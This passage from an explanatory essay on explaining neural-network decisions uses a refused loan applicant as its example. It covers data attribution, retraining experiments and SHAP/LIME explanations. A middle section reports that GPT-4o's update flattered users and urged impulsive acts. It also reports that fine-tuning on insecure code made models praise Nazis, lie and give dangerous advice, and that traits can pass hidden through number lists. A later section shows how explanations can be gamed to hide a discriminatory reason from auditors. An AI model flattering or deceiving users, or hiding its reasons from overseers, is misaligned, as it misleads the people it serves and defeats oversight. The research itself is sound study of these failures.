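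In the one-weight network, the two training steps from the previous section took the weight from 0.5 to 0.9 (x = 2) and then to 0.81 (x = 1). The second step multiplied whatever weight it received by 0.9, so only nine tenths of the first step's push of 0.40 survived. The influence of the first example on the final weight is therefore 0.36, and that of the second is −0.09. These two numbers give the following predictions:

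| Deleted example | Predicted final weight | Actual final weight |
|---|---|---|
| x = 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| x = 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The predictions are exact when only one example is missing but slightly off when both are missing, because the effect of the second example depended on the first.

Going backwards requires the state of the network at every step, including Adam's running averages. Storing every state would take too much memory, so the software saves only some of them. *GUILD* (2026) explains that the software rebuilds the rest by rerunning the training steps in between. This works only if the bank kept the records needed to rerun those steps.

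### How well MAGIC predicts retraining

To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom deleted a random 1% of the training examples, retrained the network with the same starting weights and data order, and compared its loss on a test example with MAGIC's prediction. They repeated this with other random subsets and calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses, which is 1 if the predictions put the subsets in exactly the right order and about 0 if they are no better than chance.

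For ResNet-9, a small image classifier that Ilyas and Engstrom trained on 50,000 pictures, MAGIC's average correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, it was 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than random guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the losses, while the earlier methods' estimates were so far off that Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to fit on the same graph. MAGIC's predictions became less accurate as the researchers deleted more data, up to 20%, as expected of a first-order formula.

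*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Ilyas co-authored, reports similar results with 300 retrained models per setting. The correlation for ResNet-9 was 0.91 with 1% of the data deleted and 0.78 with 5% deleted. For a language model with 92 million weights, it was above 0.99 with either amount deleted.

The language model results cover only fine-tuning. Ilyas and Engstrom started with Gemma-2B, which had already been trained on a vast amount of text, and trained a small set of added weights on about 300,000 examples of instructions and answers. MAGIC traced the model's behaviour to those examples but could not trace it to the earlier text.

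Training must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in the multipliers causes only a small change in the derivatives. Otherwise, the effect of making an example count 1% more would poorly predict the effect of making it count 2% more, let alone of deleting it. Many standard training routines are not smooth. Engineers can often find a smooth variant, though this may take some work. It is simpler to train normally for a few hundred steps and start the analysis from there, but the analysis then leaves out whatever the network learned in those steps. A bank would therefore have to plan for MAGIC before training. If an expert later retrained the network with a smooth variant, the results would describe the new network, which might not have refused the applicant.

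MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the network, and it has to run again for each prediction. This is relatively little computation for one applicant. Ilyas and Engstrom found that TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long as a training run for a single image, although further predictions add little computation. To analyse more than about 20,000 to 33,000 applicants, the bank would need less computation if it instead retrained the network once for each borrower, leaving that borrower out, because every retrained copy could score all the applicants.

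Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the computation needed by analysing combinations of predictions together. Using a tenth of the usual backward passes, their best method reached correlations of 0.34 on ResNet-9 and 0.39 on the language model. These were higher than the alternatives achieved with the same number of passes, but far lower than the full method's.

### What happens over a full training run

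In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC on language models with 86 and 152 million weights, which they trained from scratch, half on web text and half on arithmetic in four formats. They measured the loss on 200 problems that required adding and then multiplying, an order that never appeared in the arithmetic training data.

MAGIC failed when Lee and colleagues applied it to all 30,518 training steps of the smaller model. The derivatives grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step back through training. Over the whole run, that growth multiplies them by more than 10⁵⁰, which is too large for common number formats, and 45% of the scores came out as infinite or undefined. They then capped the derivatives to keep them finite, but the resulting scores had correlations of only 0.17 and 0.22 with the results of retraining. With 12 retrained models for each correlation, neither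 was distinguishable from chance.

Tracing worked much better over shorter stretches of training. When Lee and colleagues started from a saved copy of the larger model and traced only the next 100 steps, the correlations were between 0.86 and 0.99. On the smaller model, even 400 steps was too long. Tracing may work better on the bank's network, which is much smaller, but the bank should check by deleting some random groups of borrowers and retraining.

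Lee and colleagues also compared the rankings of the same blocks of text across runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers. The rank correlations were between −0.01 and 0.09, so the blocks that mattered most in one run were essentially unrelated to those that mattered most in another. The importance of whole categories of data was much more stable. When they removed all the worked examples and continued training, the model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random. (The worked examples had the same format as the test problems, which may account for part of the difference.)

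### Influence scores and real interventions

If influence scores identify the examples responsible for a behaviour, deleting those examples should weaken it. Several studies from 2026 found that it often does not. These studies used approximate methods such as EK-FAC rather than MAGIC, and generally tested larger models.

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to find which fine-tuning examples made four language models, with 1 to 7 billion weights, decline to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to rank the examples by estimated influence on this behaviour. They then retrained the models after either deleting the top or bottom 2.5% of examples or making them count double, keeping the data in the same order. The effects were weak and inconsistent, did not reliably exceed those of changing random examples, and were sometimes the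 opposite of those predicted. Making the examples count for more or less than this did not help.

Luo and colleagues then rewrote the responses in the same examples to either decline or attempt an answer. This shifted the models' behaviour strongly in the intended direction, and by more than rewriting random examples did. The ranking had therefore identified examples that could affect the behaviour, even though it did not predict the effect of removing them.

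Rosser and Lee report a similar result in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They tried to remove behaviours that a 7-billion-weight version of the language model OLMo had apparently acquired in fine-tuning, such as using bold text or telling users that their feelings are valid. Deleting the examples that various attribution methods ranked highest often had very little effect. The rankings may still have been right, because a behaviour that comes from thousands of examples, or was already latent in the model before fine-tuning, may not depend on any small set of examples.

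Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the training examples that influence methods rank highest are relevant to what the model learned. They trained models of up to a few hundred million weights with and without the sentences that contained a certain fact or grammatical pattern, to confirm that the models had learned it from those sentences. Then they checked whether influence methods would find the sentences. On average the methods ranked these sentences above others, but the results varied widely between topics. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the top ten results contained the pattern. For facts learned from Wikipedia, such as that Paris is the capital of France, 19% of the top ten results mentioned both names and 66% mentioned only one.

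Some of these failures may be fixable. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. When a single document stated each fact, TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. When 50 documents stated each fact, it found less than 10%, and a simple search for matching words did much better. Yu and colleagues concluded that the methods averaged over the whole document and so lost the signal from the few words that expressed the fact. Using a different loss and counting only the highest-scoring words raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. They still advise caution in high-stakes uses.

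These findings are compatible with the results for MAGIC. Its best correlations come from using exact derivatives, training smoothly and deleting small random subsets, which usually has a modest combined effect. Deleting the highest-scoring examples is a more drastic change, and the other methods only approximate the derivatives. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, also stress that removing a document, changing how much it counts and replacing part of the data are different interventions, and that an estimate for one does not establish the effect of another. An expert who tells a court that certain data caused a decision should therefore say which intervention they mean, and ideally show what happened when they tried it.

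### Why a list of borrowers is not a reason

Suppose that MAGIC works perfectly on the bank's network, and the bank gives the applicant a list of the hundred past borrowers who raised her score the most. She wanted to know which facts about her led to the refusal, but the list only identifies other people. She cannot correct their records or change how they repaid their loans. In practice, the bank could hardly give her the list anyway, since their loan records are confidential.

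The list also doesn't show which of these people's traits mattered. If most of the hundred had missed payments and also lived in the applicant's district, the network might have responded to either fact, or to some combination with her income. As Matlin and colleagues emphasize, a pattern that people notice in influential data is only a hypothesis, and it needs a separate test. The obvious pattern can be wrong, since networks sometimes learn traits from data that seem unrelated to them.

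It is also unlikely that any one of the hundred made the difference. The applicant's score would have to fall by 0.294 for the bank to approve her. If 5,000 past borrowers with debts like hers defaulted, deleting one would leave 4,999 others with much the same effect. Each could have an influence close to zero even though together they decided her case. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* acknowledges that influence functions may miss such redundancy. If the bank's network resembles the models that Lee and colleagues tested, another seed would also have produced a completely different list.

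Like any other explanation of the network, a correct list would not show whether the refusal was justified. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken influence estimates could lead to unwarranted blame, but even accurate estimates are no reason to blame a borrower whose only role was to default on a loan.

Data attribution is more useful to the applicant when an auditor applies it to a group of records that they already have reason to distrust. Suppose that staff at the closed branch recorded defaults that never happened. The auditor could retrain the network with 100 seeds on all the data, then with the same seeds on the data without that branch's loans. If 90 of the first hundred networks refuse the applicant and only 10 of the second hundred do, the false records very probably explain her refusal, and she has a strong argument for reversing it. Influence scores could help the auditor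 decide which branches to examine, but the evidence would come from the retraining, which would take a few hours for the bank's small network.

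## Unexpected results of training and how far they were explained

The auditor's test of the closed branch is an example of controlled retraining, which means training versions of a network that differ in one ingredient and comparing how they behave. Researchers have used this method, and developers have used weaker ones, to explain why large language models developed unintended habits during training. They often found the ingredient responsible, but seldom worked out how it produced the habit.

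### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the changes in the update. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it included changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its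 own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It thought the user ratings had probably increased the flattery further, since people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

The previous version gave more balanced answers, which is good evidence that something in the update caused the difference. It does not show which change did. To find out, OpenAI could have retrained the model without the new reward signal and then without each of the other changes, but it reported no such test.

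OpenAI had discussed the risk of this kind of flattery, usually called sycophancy, for some time, but none of its release tests tracked it. The update's results on the standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

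### Goblins in later models

OpenAI investigated a sillier habit more thoroughly. After it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%, and later models mentioned goblins and similar creatures even more. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

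The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference. To explain the rest, OpenAI compared the model's training answers to the same problems, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. In 76.2% of the datasets, a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the answers with those words.

That did not explain why the model also mentioned goblins when nobody had selected the Nerdy personality. OpenAI found that mentions had grown during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, and concluded that the habit had spread from one setting to the other. It also found many mentions of goblins in the data it used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. Some of the model's rewarded answers had probably become training examples, which then reinforced the habit.

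This is much better evidence than OpenAI offered for GPT-4o, because this time OpenAI measured how the suspected signal scored the behaviour. But it did not report training a copy of the model without that signal. When it later removed the signal, it also filtered creature words out of the training data, so a drop in mentions of goblins would not show which step had worked. It also did not explain why a signal for nerdy playfulness favoured goblins.

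### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In a controlled experiment in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. But it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Here, a misaligned answer is roughly one that shows malicious intent or promotes illegal or unethical acts.

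How often it happened depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards for producing interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 they had fixed in advance.

Betley and colleagues trained two kinds of control model, and neither became broadly misaligned. One learned from the same requests with secure code as the answers, which rules out fine-tuning on code in general as the cause. The other learned from the insecure answers, but with requests that asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. This result suggests that flawed code is not enough to cause broad misalignment, and that it matters whether the user asked for it. They suggested that a legitimate request lets the model produce the code without any assumption of bad intentions.

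The second control was weaker than it first appeared. Dubiński and colleagues repeated it with a newer model, GPT-4.1, and again found almost no misalignment on the ordinary questions. But when they reworded the questions to resemble the training requests, for instance by mentioning materials for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code still gave almost no misaligned answers. The same rewording had little effect on GPT-4o, which gave misaligned answers 0.3% of the time.

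*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), a later study that looked inside the models, first showed that the problem was not specific to code. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Each dataset caused misalignment, while good advice on the same subjects did not. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

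Wang and colleagues compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using a tool that splits it into 2.1 million recurring patterns, called features. One feature that had become more active also responds strongly to text in which morally questionable characters speak, so they named it the "toxic persona". Artificially strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They propose that the model had learned to imitate such characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning strengthened this ability because it made bad answers more likely. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four other models and traced them to web documents that included many stories about villains and domination.

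The interventions show that the feature can cause misalignment, but how fine-tuning strengthened it is less certain. Wang and colleagues found that different datasets led to different kinds of misbehaviour, and that no single feature matched any of them. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports only limited evidence for stable internal signs of emergent misalignment. It also reports that an apparently rapid recovery after a few good examples came largely from differences in response length.

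The effect is also far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 openly available models on insecure code, using two random seeds for each. Only two models became misaligned with both seeds, and three more did with only one. Misalignment usually appeared after a model had mostly learned the coding task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training earlier would have avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the coding performance. Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, however, made all 12 models misaligned.

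### Preferences learned from numbers

An auditor could see that something was wrong with the insecure code by reading it, but reading the data would not help with subliminal learning, an effect that Alex Cloud and colleagues described and named in 2025. They instructed a language model, the "teacher", to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that referred to owls, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the "student", on the lists. The student named owls as its favourite animal more often than before.

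The effect can be large. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 100,000 lists from a teacher model instructed to love cats. When asked which animal they loved, the students named cats in 42% of answers, compared with 8% for the original model. When the teacher was instructed to hate cats, its students still named cats as an animal they loved in 39% of answers. The instruction made a much larger difference for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65% of answers when the teacher was told to love it and 3% when it was told to hate it.

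Several controls show that the trait comes from the teacher's numbers. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank, Bhatia and colleagues trained a student on lists from a teacher that had been given no special instruction, and the student's internal activity shifted very little in the direction associated with each trait. Cloud and colleagues found that a student did not pick up the trait when it was built on a different model from the teacher's. They also found that shuffling the numbers within each response removed the effect, as *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes. The lists therefore do not contain a message about owls that any reader could decode.

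A tiny network shows why the shared starting point matters. Suppose one weight, w, determines both a preference for cats, 2w, and a number, 3w. Training the teacher to prefer cats more raises w from 1 to 1.1, so its number rises from 3 to 3.3. A student that also starts at w = 1 and learns only to produce 3.3 must raise w to 1.1 as well, so its preference for cats rises from 2 to 2.2. Suppose another student computes its number as −3w and starts at w = −1. Its number also starts at 3, but to reach 3.3 it must lower w to −1.1, so its preference for cats falls from −2 to −2.2.

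Cloud and colleagues proved a general theorem about this. Let Δ be a small change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J be the table of rates at which the outputs that the student imitates change with each weight. The teacher's change shifts those outputs by about JΔ. If the student starts from the same original weights and takes one small gradient step to imitate the shifted outputs, the step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. Its overlap with the teacher's change is

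Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

which cannot be negative. If Δ was itself a gradient step towards some trait, the student's step also moves it towards that trait, unless the teacher's change left the imitated outputs unaffected. This holds whatever the training inputs are about.

The theorem covers only the first step, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that later steps are not guaranteed to point the same way, especially once the teacher has moved far from the common starting point. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested a whole training run. Their teacher was a small network with ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The student was trained only to match the three extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it recognised 55% of real digits, compared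 with 10% by chance.

On average, the student's gradients pointed only very slightly towards better digit recognition, but they did so in 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed that small component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still matched the extra outputs just as well. This is an unusually complete explanation of a training result, because they identified the responsible part of each weight update and tested it by removing it. To do this, they had to know which trait to look for.

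The explanation for language models is less complete. Blank and colleagues found that the instruction to love an animal acts much like adding a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the teacher's internal activity. The student learns a similar vector, and undoing the change along it removed over half, but not all, of the student's new preference. Training with the Adam update rule transmitted the preference, whereas training with the plain rule did not, even though both fitted the training numbers about equally well. Blank and colleagues attribute this to a few weights with very large gradients, which dominate the updates under the plain rule but not under Adam, though they say they lack a principled explanation.

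In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that subliminal learning disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small set of added ones. It also depended on the wording of the conversation. In one setting, the student model gave wolves as its answer 50% of the time when the conversation began with the same standard instruction as in training, but only 13% of the time without it, compared with 9% for the original model. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile, but do not explain why correcting errors in the digits should alter the weights that encode a preference for wolves.

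The effect is fragile, but it shows that reading the training data may not reveal what a network will learn from it. An auditor could read all 100,000 lists without finding any mention of cats, and influence functions could only direct the auditor to particular lists. The trained weights may be more informative. Amjith and colleagues compared each student's weights with the original model's and translated the overall change into words, which identified the trait of nearly every student.

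The refused applicant's bank has little reason to worry about this effect, because its network started from random weights and learned from the records of real borrowers. The risk is greater for a bank that fine-tunes a language model on text written by another copy of the same model.

### The limits of controlled retraining

Controlled retraining can miss causes that act together, as OpenAI suspects the changes to GPT-4o did. Suppose the bank had recently made three changes to its training, each of which added 0.1 to the applicant's score, which would otherwise have been 0.494. Undoing any one change would lower her score from 0.794 to 0.694, so the bank would still refuse her, although undoing all three would get her approved.

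Testing every combination of the three changes requires eight versions of the network. For the bank's small network, with 100 seeds per version and a minute per run, this would take about 13 hours. The same test on a large language model would require far too much computation, which may be why OpenAI relied on comparing outputs.

The choice of test questions can also hide an effect. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 25% when told to format its answers as Python code. An expert who retrains the bank's network should therefore test it on people who resemble the applicant, because an average over all borrowers could hide a problem that affects only a few.

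Predicting such effects is harder than finding their causes afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment. Researchers have since found some warning signs. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict how misaligned its answers would become. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature become more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although their behavioural tests still showed no misalignment.

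Both methods look for a problem researchers had already discovered. A developer may still have reason to expect trouble even if it cannot predict the exact form, which matters if a court asks what was foreseeable. OpenAI did not predict what the GPT-4o update would do, but it knew about the risk of sycophancy and had heard its testers' doubts before the release.

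## Explaining a single decision with feature scores and counterfactuals

Retraining can show what made a network behave as it does in general, but the refused applicant mostly wants to know which facts about her affected her score. Engineers usually try to answer this with local explanations. Some give a number to each fact, or "feature", while counterfactual explanations describe a change to the facts that would have led to a different decision.

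### How the methods work

The simplest feature scores are gradients. The software uses the chain rule to adjust the weights during training, and can also use it to calculate how the applicant's score changes with each of her twenty facts. If the gradient for her debts is 0.02 per $1,000, another $1,000 of debt would raise her score by about 0.02. This is reliable only for small changes, so researchers have devised variants that combine gradients from many versions of the application. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many slightly altered copies. Integrated Gradients starts from a reference applicant, changes all the facts in small steps until they match hers, and adds up the effect of each fact along the way.

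LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, fits a simple formula to the network's behaviour on applications similar to the applicant's. It makes, say, 1,000 copies of her application with random changes and runs them through the network. It then finds the linear formula (a constant plus a slope times each fact) that best matches the network's scores, giving more weight to the copies most like the original. The explanation consists of the slopes. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) converts each slope into a contribution by multiplying it by the difference between the applicant's value and the average value.

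SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses a formula from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work among the people who did it. Here, each of the applicant's twenty facts gets a share, called its SHAP value, of the difference between her score and the average score. If the average score is 0.3, her SHAP values add up to 0.494.

To calculate them, the software needs a value v(S) for every set S of facts. This is the average score when the facts in S have the applicant's values and the rest come from other people. The SHAP value of fact j is

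φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) )

where n is the number of facts, |S| is the number in S, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out j. We can imagine someone revealing the applicant's facts one at a time in random order. The part in square brackets is the probability that exactly the facts in S come before j. The SHAP value is therefore the average amount by which the expected score changes when j is revealed.

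SHAP commonly fills in the missing facts in one of two ways. Interventional SHAP takes them from randomly chosen people, while conditional SHAP takes them only from people who share the facts in S. Suppose a network uses income and ignores years in the job, but the two always rise together. Interventional SHAP gives all the credit to income, while conditional SHAP gives half of it to years in the job. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that the two versions can contradict each other on credit data, where facts such as age, tenure and account balance are often correlated.

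A counterfactual explanation comes from a search for the smallest change to the applicant's facts that would get her approved. For example, the bank would have approved her if her debts had been $8,000 lower and she had missed one fewer payment. The Court of Justice of the European Union has suggested that such an explanation may be enough in some cases. Someone must first decide how to compare changes, because the data don't determine whether $1,000 of debt is a bigger change than one missed payment. Most software only looks for some nearby application that the network would approve. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls this a weak counterfactual and reserves "strong counterfactual" for one that is certain to be the nearest.

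### Four correct answers about one refusal

A simple example shows how much the choice of method matters. Suppose a bank grants a loan only if the applicant has a high income and low debts, and one applicant has a low income and high debts. The output is 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. The four combinations of income and debts are equally common, so the average output is 0.25.

Her low income and her debts are each enough to make the output 0, so v is 0.25 when neither fact is known and 0 otherwise. The SHAP value of her income is ½ · (0 − 0.25) + ½ · (0 − 0) = −0.125, and the calculation for her debts is identical. The two values add up to −0.25, the difference between her output and the average.

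However, the only counterfactual that would get her the loan is to both raise her income and pay off her debts. If income and debts are amounts of money, each with a cut-off, and she is not right at either cut-off, a tiny change in either amount would not alter the decision, so both gradients are zero.

The slopes LIME produces depend on how quickly a copy's weight falls as the copy becomes less like her application. If all four combinations get the same weight, the slope is 0.5 for both a high income and low debts. If each change from her application halves the weight, both slopes are 0.33, and they approach zero as the weights concentrate more on her application.

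| Method | Income | Debts | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | Would a tiny change make a difference? |
| LIME (weight halves with each change) | 0.33 | 0.33 | Which linear formula best fits cases like hers? |
| SHAP | −0.125 | −0.125 | How do her facts account for the gap between her result and the average? |
| Counterfactual | Raise | Reduce | What would get her the loan? |

All four answers are correct but easy to confuse. If the applicant learned that her debts had counted against her by 0.125, she might pay them off and reapply, and the bank would still refuse her.

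SHAP distinguishes her from an applicant with a high income and high debts, whose values would be +0.125 for income and −0.375 for debts. But SHAP values also depend on who else is in the data. If only 10% of people got the loan, her two values would be −0.05 each, even though the bank's rule and her own facts would be the same.

### Disagreement in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-one of them had often seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One described a refused loan where a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

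Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on several kinds of data. The methods disagreed more about 1,000 German loan applicants than about criminal defendants, possibly because the loan data had 20 features instead of seven. They disagreed at least as much when explaining neural networks as when explaining logistic regression. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely about images, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The researchers also showed conflicting explanations to people who use these methods. In 86% of the responses, users relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or admitted that they didn't know what to do.

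Later studies of credit data also found both agreement and disagreement. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), LIME and SHAP shared eight of their ten most important features, but the feature LIME ranked first, owning a home, was only eleventh in SHAP's ranking. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) rated both methods highly unstable on a neural network trained on bank and home-equity loan data. In *XALIGN* (2026), however, LIME and two versions of SHAP showed similar patterns on the German data for the length and size of the loan and the state of the applicant's current account.

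Agreement between methods is some evidence that an explanation is not a quirk of one method, but it does not prove that it is right. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) even describes a way to train networks so that the methods agree more. Disagreement does not prove that an explanation is wrong either, as the two-fact example shows.

Selbæk and Hammer tested explanations more directly by trying to rebuild each model's predictions from them. They pooled the explanations of many predictions, drew a curve for each feature showing how its contribution varied with its value, and added up the curves to predict the model's output for new cases. They measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. Across 13 datasets and four types of model, including neural networks, SHAP scored 0.80 and LIME 0.54. Rescaling LIME's curves, whose slopes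 tend to be too small, raised its score to 0.76. When they shuffled the values within each curve, both methods scored below zero.

SHAP values therefore contain a lot of information about such models, at least for an auditor who has them for many cases. The applicant gets them for only one case. Pooling cases can also hide differences that matter to her. Selbæk and Hammer found almost no difference between interventional and conditional SHAP in this test, although the two can contradict each other about an individual.

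The random seed can also change an explanation. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) retrained models with different seeds and ranked the features by their overall SHAP importance. The ranking was unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets. In their example, a credit model uses income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated. Each could rank higher than the other in about half of the retrained models.

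Caraker and colleagues also proved that this is unavoidable for a single model. If two features contain much the same information, some equally good models will rely more on one and some more on the other, so no fixed ranking can be faithful to all of them. Averaging over 25 or more models makes the ranking stable, but leaves such features tied. These results are about a model's overall behaviour, and many of the models were ensembles of decision trees. But the refused applicant could face the same problem, because the main reason the bank gave her could depend on the seed even if every seed led to a refusal.

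### Models built to look harmless

A bank can exploit these methods to hide a reason for its decisions. Suppose half of its applicants were born abroad and have short credit histories, while the other half were born locally and have long ones. The network assigns a risk of 1 to everyone in the first group and 0 to everyone in the second. No applicant has either of the other two combinations of birthplace and credit history, so the network's outputs for those combinations never affect a decision.

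Interventional SHAP uses those outputs anyway, because it combines features from different people. Suppose the network would give a risk of 1 to someone born abroad with a long credit history, and 0 to someone born locally with a short one. For a refused applicant who was born abroad and has a short credit history, SHAP then attributes 0.5 to her birthplace and nothing to her credit history. If the bank swaps the network's outputs for the two hypothetical people, SHAP reverses these attributions, even though every real applicant still gets the same score.

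Both explanations are faithful, since each network responds to the missing combinations as the SHAP values imply, but the second looks much better for the bank. An auditor who ignored the explanations and compared the two groups' scores would find the difference immediately.

Günther and colleagues recount the history of such manipulation. In 2020, Slack and colleagues, and separately Anders and colleagues, showed that dishonest providers can fool many local explanation methods. In 2024, Sharma and colleagues showed that developers can exploit disagreement between methods to build models that always come with harmless explanations. That same year, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg found that local explanations are hard to audit afterwards.

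### When an explanation is informative

A faithful explanation may still reveal very little. Günther and colleagues give the example of an "explanation" that merely repeats the score, which is perfectly faithful but teaches nobody anything. They therefore ask how much an explanation narrows down what the network could be.

One test of whether an explanation is informative starts with the set of functions that the network might be, given what the recipient already knows. The applicant's score rules out every function that would have given her a different score. The explanation then rules out every function that would have had a different explanation. The explanation is informative if it leaves a less complex set than the score alone did.

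In the two-fact example, there are 16 possible rules for granting loans, since each of the four combinations of facts can lead to a loan or a refusal. Knowing that the applicant was refused leaves eight. If she also knows that the combinations are equally common, the SHAP values of −0.125 leave only the true rule. A weak counterfactual, which shows only that she would get the loan with a high income and low debts, would instead leave four.

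Counting does not work for networks, because there are infinitely many functions they might be. Günther and colleagues instead use a standard measure called Rademacher complexity. To find it, we pick n people at random, toss a coin to label each of them +1 or −1, and look for the function in the set F that best matches these labels:

Rₙ(F) = average of max over f in F of (1/n) · Σᵢ σᵢ · f(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ stands for the facts about person i and σᵢ for their label. If the set contains a matching function for every possible way of labeling the n people, we learn nothing about how the network treats them from knowing that it belongs to the set. An explanation is not informative if the functions consistent with it can still match every labeling.

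Gradients fail this test if the network could be any differentiable function, meaning roughly any function without jumps or sharp corners. We can take a function that matches the random labels and bend it only very near the applicant, so that it has the required gradient there and its output for everyone else stays the same. We therefore learn nothing about the others from the gradient.

The same is true of functions that are almost linear but have tiny ripples. Adding a ripple of height 0.001 to a score that rises by 0.01 per unit of debt hardly changes the score, but if the ripple repeats often enough, the gradient can be anything from −0.99 to 1.01.

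A weak counterfactual gives us one more known point, an application that the network would approve. A flexible enough function can match both this point and all the random labels, so the counterfactual doesn't limit the decisions on other applications.

SHAP takes other people's facts into account, but an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with hers. If all the facts vary continuously, a random person will almost never share one. A decision tree of unlimited depth can then give n random people any outputs without changing her SHAP values. It puts those people in regions small enough to avoid the inputs that her SHAP values depend on, and adjusts other outputs to keep the average the same. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative for such trees. They prove the same for models that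 add up a separate effect for each fact, if those effects can be arbitrarily complicated, even though SHAP correctly recovers each effect at the applicant's own values.

Günther and colleagues argue that a local explanation should tell us something about the network's behaviour on other inputs, because all of these methods examine that behaviour. They are replying to the objection that a local explanation only needs to explain one decision. The point also matters in practice, because the other inputs include the applicant's own application with slightly lower debts. If an explanation reveals nothing about that input, she cannot use it to decide what to do next.

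### The impossibility theorems

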